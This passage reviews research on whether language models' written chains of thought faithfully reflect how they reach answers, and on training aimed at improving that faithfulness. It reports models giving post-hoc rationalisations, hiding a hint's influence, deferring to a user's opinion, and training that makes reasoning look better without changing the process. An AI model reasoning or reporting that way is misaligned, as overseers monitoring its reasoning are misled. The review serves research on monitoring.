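Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on reasoning written to fit the answer. That kind of reasoning may not be the cause, because the training questions contained little mathematics of the kind tested and the researchers did not report a score after training on ordinary reasoning. They did compare the two on a benchmark of open-ended requests, using 16,000 training examples, and training on ordinary reasoning gave a slightly higher score (45.2 versus 44.0).

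### Changing only the order

A chain of thought usually differs from a later explanation in its length and structure, in the instructions behind it, and in the training that shaped it. Even order on the page combines two things, namely whether the explanation can draw on the answer and whether the answer can draw on the explanation. To separate them, an experimenter could take one model with its hidden reasoning switched off, make the same request every time (say, three factors in exactly three short sentences), and use three arrangements:

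| Arrangement | Can the explanation draw on the answer? | Can the answer draw on the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then answer | No | Yes |
| Answer, then explanation | Yes | No |
| Each written in a separate context | No | No |

Explanations written before the answer and explanations written separately would be the same kind of text, since the model sees only the question in both cases. If those written before the answer predicted the model's behaviour better, it would have to be because the model had used them to produce its answer. Comparing explanations written separately with those written after the answer would show whether seeing the answer makes an explanation more or less accurate.

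Observers would then predict the model's answers to changed questions, and the model would have to answer them under the same arrangement. A loan model that explains first may decide differently from one that answers immediately, and an explanation should not be scored lower for failing to describe a procedure the model didn't use.

Siegel and colleagues come closest to this among these studies, because they gave the same models the same questions and length instructions in both orders. But telling a model to be concise doesn't guarantee equal length, and they counted mentions of words instead of testing predictions. The T5 experiment by Atanasova and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of seeing the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a better measure and randomises the order. Comparing the two orders for its Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the study that aren't reasoning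 models, would be a fairly direct test.

Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers should measure explanatory faithfulness whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. They accept that explanations seem to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but call this "useful, but unsustainable", because more capable models will do more of their reasoning before they write anything. That is plausible for a loan decision or a diagnosis from a short record. It is less plausible for the final order of the cups after a very long series of swaps, because a model will still have to write down intermediate results. An explanation written before the answer can include the intermediate results the model used.

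## Do the tests agree, and does training on them help?

An explanation that includes an intermediate result is faithful only if the model computed that result and used it. To check a test of faithfulness, researchers would have to compare its findings with what the model did, which nobody knows for most questions. Human judges can't determine this either, because they see only the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, state that there is no gold standard, so existing measures are only proxies. Researchers have therefore compared the tests with one another and tried to build cases where they know whether the explanation is faithful.

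### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure *self-consistency*, which is weaker than faithfulness. A typical test edits the model's input and checks whether the new output is consistent with the old one. A model could pass such a test even if separate parts of the network produced its answers and its explanations. It could also contradict itself while using the same parameters for both.

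The argument is strong against tests that edit the question but weaker against tests that edit the written reasoning, because the model uses that text as input when it computes the answer. If changing one number in the reasoning changes the answer, the experimenter has found a cause, though not how the model got from the number to the answer. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the worry by proving that a test based only on a model's responses to interventions cannot separate two mechanisms that respond identically. This is nearly true by definition, but it means that more tests of the same kind won't settle the matter.

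Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are some of their results for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, as the percentage of explanations that each test counted as faithful:

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the question | 65 | 52 | 58 |
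| Suggest an answer | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The GPT-2 column shows one source of the disagreement. This old, weak model gave the same answer whatever the researchers did to its reasoning. An unchanged answer counts as unfaithful when the reasoning is cut short but as faithful when it is paraphrased, so the same behaviour scored 0% on the first test and 100% on the second. This kind of disagreement shows that the tests' scores don't estimate a single quantity, not that any of the tests is wrong.

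### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which requires no edits designed to change the answer. Like Wiegreffe and colleagues' test of feature importance, it compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. The contributions are *Shapley values*, which come from a method for dividing credit among the members of a team. The researcher hides some of the input words, restores word j, and records how much the probability of the output rises or falls. The word's contribution is a weighted average over the possible sets S of other visible words:

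φ_j = average over S of [p(output | S and j) − p(output | S)]

In practice the researcher samples some of these sets, because there are far too many to try. Dividing by the total size of all the contributions makes the answer and the explanation comparable:

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|

An explanation has many tokens, so the researcher calculates r_j for each and averages the results. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the lists for the answer and the explanation. It is 1 if the two lists are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if opposite.

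Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant and explains that debt payments take nearly half of the income. The contributions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Debts | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "Refuse" | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the explanation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

CC-SHAP = (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (√0.44 × √0.46) ≈ 0.71

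The income lowers the score because it made refusal less likely but the words of the explanation more likely, even though the explanation is right to mention it. The postcode raises the score although the explanation never mentions it. Wiegreffe and colleagues' test has the same weakness. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that a high score is not enough to show faithfulness, but they hold that inputs must contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation for the explanation to be faithful. The income example suggests that even this requirement is too strong.

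Most of the reported CC-SHAP scores lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to score higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. The paper acknowledges that CC-SHAP is another measure of self-consistency, though one that comes closer to the model's internal workings.

### Building cases with a known answer

If the true process is unknown, an experimenter can try to install a known one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by editing facts in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one version of the model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second.

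Another task asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2. It is still 2 for a model edited to classify countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, but now the two fruits are the countertop and the kiwifruit. Zaman and Srivastava scored each measure of faithfulness by its *diagnosticity*:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

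On Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all seven measures tested, including CC-SHAP and the edits to the chain of thought, often failed to do better than chance. Measures with a continuous score did better than those that give only a yes or no. This is partly to be expected, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same result, and the definition counts a tie as a miss.

The poor results are a serious warning, but they depend on the edits having worked as intended. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights, and used explanations they constructed themselves. A model might answer no because the prompt contradicts what it learned about Rihanna, regardless of which job the prompt mentions. Neither explanation would then be much more faithful than the other, and failing to separate them would not show a flaw in the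 measure.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human labels instead. Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They marked a chain as unfaithful if it looked like post-hoc rationalisation, or if its steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, making up 24% of the signs recorded.

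The experts' final agreement was high, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement shows that they came to share a standard, but not that the standard matches what the models computed. They could have labelled a chain unfaithful when the model had only left a step unwritten, or labelled a smooth rationalisation faithful. The labels also correlate with correctness. By the paper's counts, the experts judged 204 of 393 chains with wrong answers unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of 790 chains with right answers (23%). Unfaithful reasoning may lead to more mistakes, or bad arguments may look unfaithful even when they are not.

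*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* reports how well several existing methods reproduce these labels. The figures below are for Qwen3 and give *balanced accuracy*, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Mathematics | Logic | Misconceptions | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.505 |
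| Information gain (from output probabilities) | 0.631 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.552 |
| Answer tracing (from output probabilities) | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.545 |
| A language model as judge | 0.673 | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.444 |
| Probe on the last token of the reasoning | 0.730 | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.517 |

No method did well on every subject, and all did about as well as guessing on biology. The paper's own detector, which tracks the model's activations as the model writes, averaged 0.749 on these four sets and one other, compared with 0.655 for the best existing method. But the detector learned from labelled examples, so on the four expert-labelled sets it may have learned to predict which chains the experts would reject rather than to detect what the model did.

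Even a single detector may give different verdicts on the same explanation when it is run again. Mohammad and colleagues tried six kinds of detector on about 15,000 chains of thought, and attribute over 80% of the instability in the verdicts to random variation between runs. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector did almost as well as the special detector they had designed. Running the test several times is a minimum precaution before acting on a verdict about a single explanation.

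### When the test changes the computation

Editing the reasoning can also change how the model produces its answer, so the experimenter measures a process the model would not otherwise have used. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, where they had the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

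They changed the second "511" to "611", so a model that uses the written number should write 641 next instead of 541. Across 256 sums, GPT-OSS followed the changed number at this step only 21.1% of the time, which would normally suggest that it hardly uses the step.

Kang and colleagues then controlled which earlier tokens the model's attention drew on. They recorded attention patterns while the model worked on 20 other sums, and imposed those patterns on the edited text:

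| Attention pattern | Followed the changed number (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1 |
| Copied from runs with an edit | 14.7 |
| Copied from runs without an edit | 73.3 |

The middle row is a control, in which imposing a pattern did not by itself make the model follow the number. The effect therefore depended on taking the pattern from undisturbed reasoning. The model normally seems to use the written number, and the edit seems to shift its attention elsewhere.

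A result in the paper's appendix suggests what causes the shift. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of one step and the start of the next. The model followed the change 9.4% of the time when the researchers changed only the first copy, and 100% of the time when they changed both. Changing one copy makes the text contradict itself, which never happens in an ordinary correct run, and the model then relies on other information, such as the original numbers. Changing every copy of a result would be a simple improvement to many editing tests.

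The edit can itself create unfaithful reasoning. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an inserted error, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they read. In another 10%, it added a step to cancel the error out. In one of these, the researchers had changed 100 to 500 in the working for 252 + 175, and the model continued with "252 + 500 − 325". This gives the right total, but the model had no reason to subtract 325 before the edit.

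Like redundancy, this mainly makes negative results hard to interpret, so some of the very low dependence figures for general-purpose models could be too low. If the answer changes, the text clearly had an effect. (Kang and colleagues cite evidence of the opposite error too, where changing a model's activations switches on a route that is normally dormant. That matters more for patching and steering than for edits to the text.)

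It is unclear how far the effect extends. The attention experiment used one model, standardised reasoning and sums that the model might be able to do without writing anything, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Fixing the attention is also artificial, so 73.3% does not estimate how often the model normally uses the number. On a long series of cup swaps, the model would be much less able to reach the answer without its written steps. Kang and colleagues suspect that the problem persists on harder tasks because each step is still easy, but they did not test this.

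### How ordinary training can make reasoning idle

A model may learn to bypass its written steps without anyone rewarding it for hiding anything. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, showed this with small transformers that learned arithmetic from scratch. Each training example had a question, one written step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

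The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The researchers corrupted some of the examples, with one probability of replacing a number in the question and another of replacing the first number in the written step. The answer always stayed correct for the original question.

To see what a trained model had learned, they changed its written step. Given "2 × 9 − 19 → 41 − 19", a model should answer 22 if it uses the step and 96 if it skips it. Both procedures always give the same answer in clean training data, so the data favours neither. The models still learned to use the step, apparently because one subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication and a subtraction.

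The models used the written steps to reach the answer until the share of steps the researchers had corrupted passed a threshold. They then switched to computing the answer from the question. The threshold depended on how unreliable the questions were. Unfaithfulness fell when the researchers made the question harder, so that skipping the step took three operations instead of two.

With moderate noise, a model first learned the format, then used the step, then went through a mixed period, and finally skipped the step. Its uncertainty about the answer rose during the mixed period. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of implicit self-verification, in which the model resolves a conflict between the question and the step. But a model halfway between two procedures would also be uncertain, so the rise alone isn't enough to show self-verification.

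These models are tiny and use a single step of reasoning, but it is easy to imagine the same cause affecting larger ones. Written solutions often contain mistakes and still end in the right answer. A model trained on enough of these solutions would predict answers better by relying less on the steps, at least where it can reach the answer without them. It would still write the steps, because the training text contains them.

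### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would add a term that scores related responses together:

objective = usual training objective + λ × consistency across related responses

Here λ sets the weight given to consistency. One of their applications is faithful chains of thought, where the model's description of its behaviour has to match that behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank's point still holds, because a match does not reveal the process, but matching descriptions would still be useful. If a loan model uses postcodes but its description states that it doesn't, training could either correct the description or stop the model using postcodes, and a bank should want to know which had happened.

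Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to change the description. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a two-option question and add a hint, such as the user's opinion. Have the model answer with and without the hint.
2. Show a second model, the simulator, the question with the hint and the reasoning and answer that followed. The simulator predicts what the first model answers without the hint.
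3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence correctly, trying up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely, then repeat.

The method does not penalise the model for following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut her husband was saving, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B wrote that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that, although it would normally answer yes, it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

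A model that always confessed to following hints would never miss one, so Hase and Potts used a score that also penalises false confessions:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

Their main result is a gain of 35 points on this score, and GPT-OSS 120B gained between 31 and 48 points on four datasets. On the sentence-pair task, the share of real influences that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test to a model in its prompt helped much less than training did. The improvement also extended to types of hint that the researchers had excluded from training.

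The improvement did not carry over to everything. When a hint argued *against* an option, for instance by labelling it incorrect, the largest Qwen3 model's score rose only from 53 to 57, while it rose from 34 to 72 for hints that favoured an option. Hase and Potts also tried the method on closely related questions that contained no hint, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, and the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict rather than from more informative reasoning. Training on either hints or related questions didn't help with the other.

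So the models got much better at reporting a certain kind of influence, which helps anyone monitoring for it. The low rate of false alarms suggests they probably don't just report that influence whether or not it was there. But the improvement transferred unevenly, which suggests they did not learn to report their reasoning in general. A bank that trained its model to report the influence of professors' opinions would still have to test whether it reports the influence of postcodes.

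### Training on one measure and testing on the others

Sun and colleagues used a framework called FaithMATE to study whether gains on one measure of faithfulness carry over to others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model on the best-scoring chain. In a second version, they trained it to prefer the best chain over the worst. Then they scored the trained model on the other measures. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on science and logic questions.

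They divide the measures into two groups. Most *contextual* measures edit the reasoning text, though the group also includes CC-SHAP. *Parametric* measures erase a step's content from the model's weights, as Tutek and colleagues did. Training on contextual measures improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 comparisons (83%), and training on parametric faithfulness improved contextual measures in 47 of 55 (85%).

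Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target. The counts alone hardly support this, because they are nearly equal and the second count leaves out five comparisons from one Llama configuration. Including those would put the second figure between 78% and 87%. The better evidence is that results varied widely depending on which contextual measure was the training target. On the science questions, training on the dots test raised the parametric score by 0.040, close to the gain from training on that score directly, while training on inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

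Training on one contextual measure did not reliably improve even the other contextual measures. It raised another measure's score in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because only the paraphrasing test rewards answers that stay the same. A model could learn to change its answer after any change to its text, which would improve its score on the inserted-mistakes test and worsen it on the paraphrasing test.

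Training on a measure helps only as far as the measure tracks faithfulness, and nobody has an independent way to check that. Training can also make the written reasoning look better without changing how the model reaches its answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the correct answer to a question about a good way to improve health is a spa trip. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the spa trip while writing that it might not improve general health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, and that rest promotes health. The second argument is better, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model now chooses the spa trip for that reason.

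The researchers also merged pairs of trained models by adding together the weight changes from training. In one merged Llama model, the scores rose from 0.12 to 0.38 for cutting the reasoning short and from 0.15 to 0.38 for replacing it with dots. The paraphrasing score, which should be close to 0, moved slightly further away, from −0.022 to −0.040. Anyone who measured only the first two would have reported that the reasoning had become two to three times as faithful.
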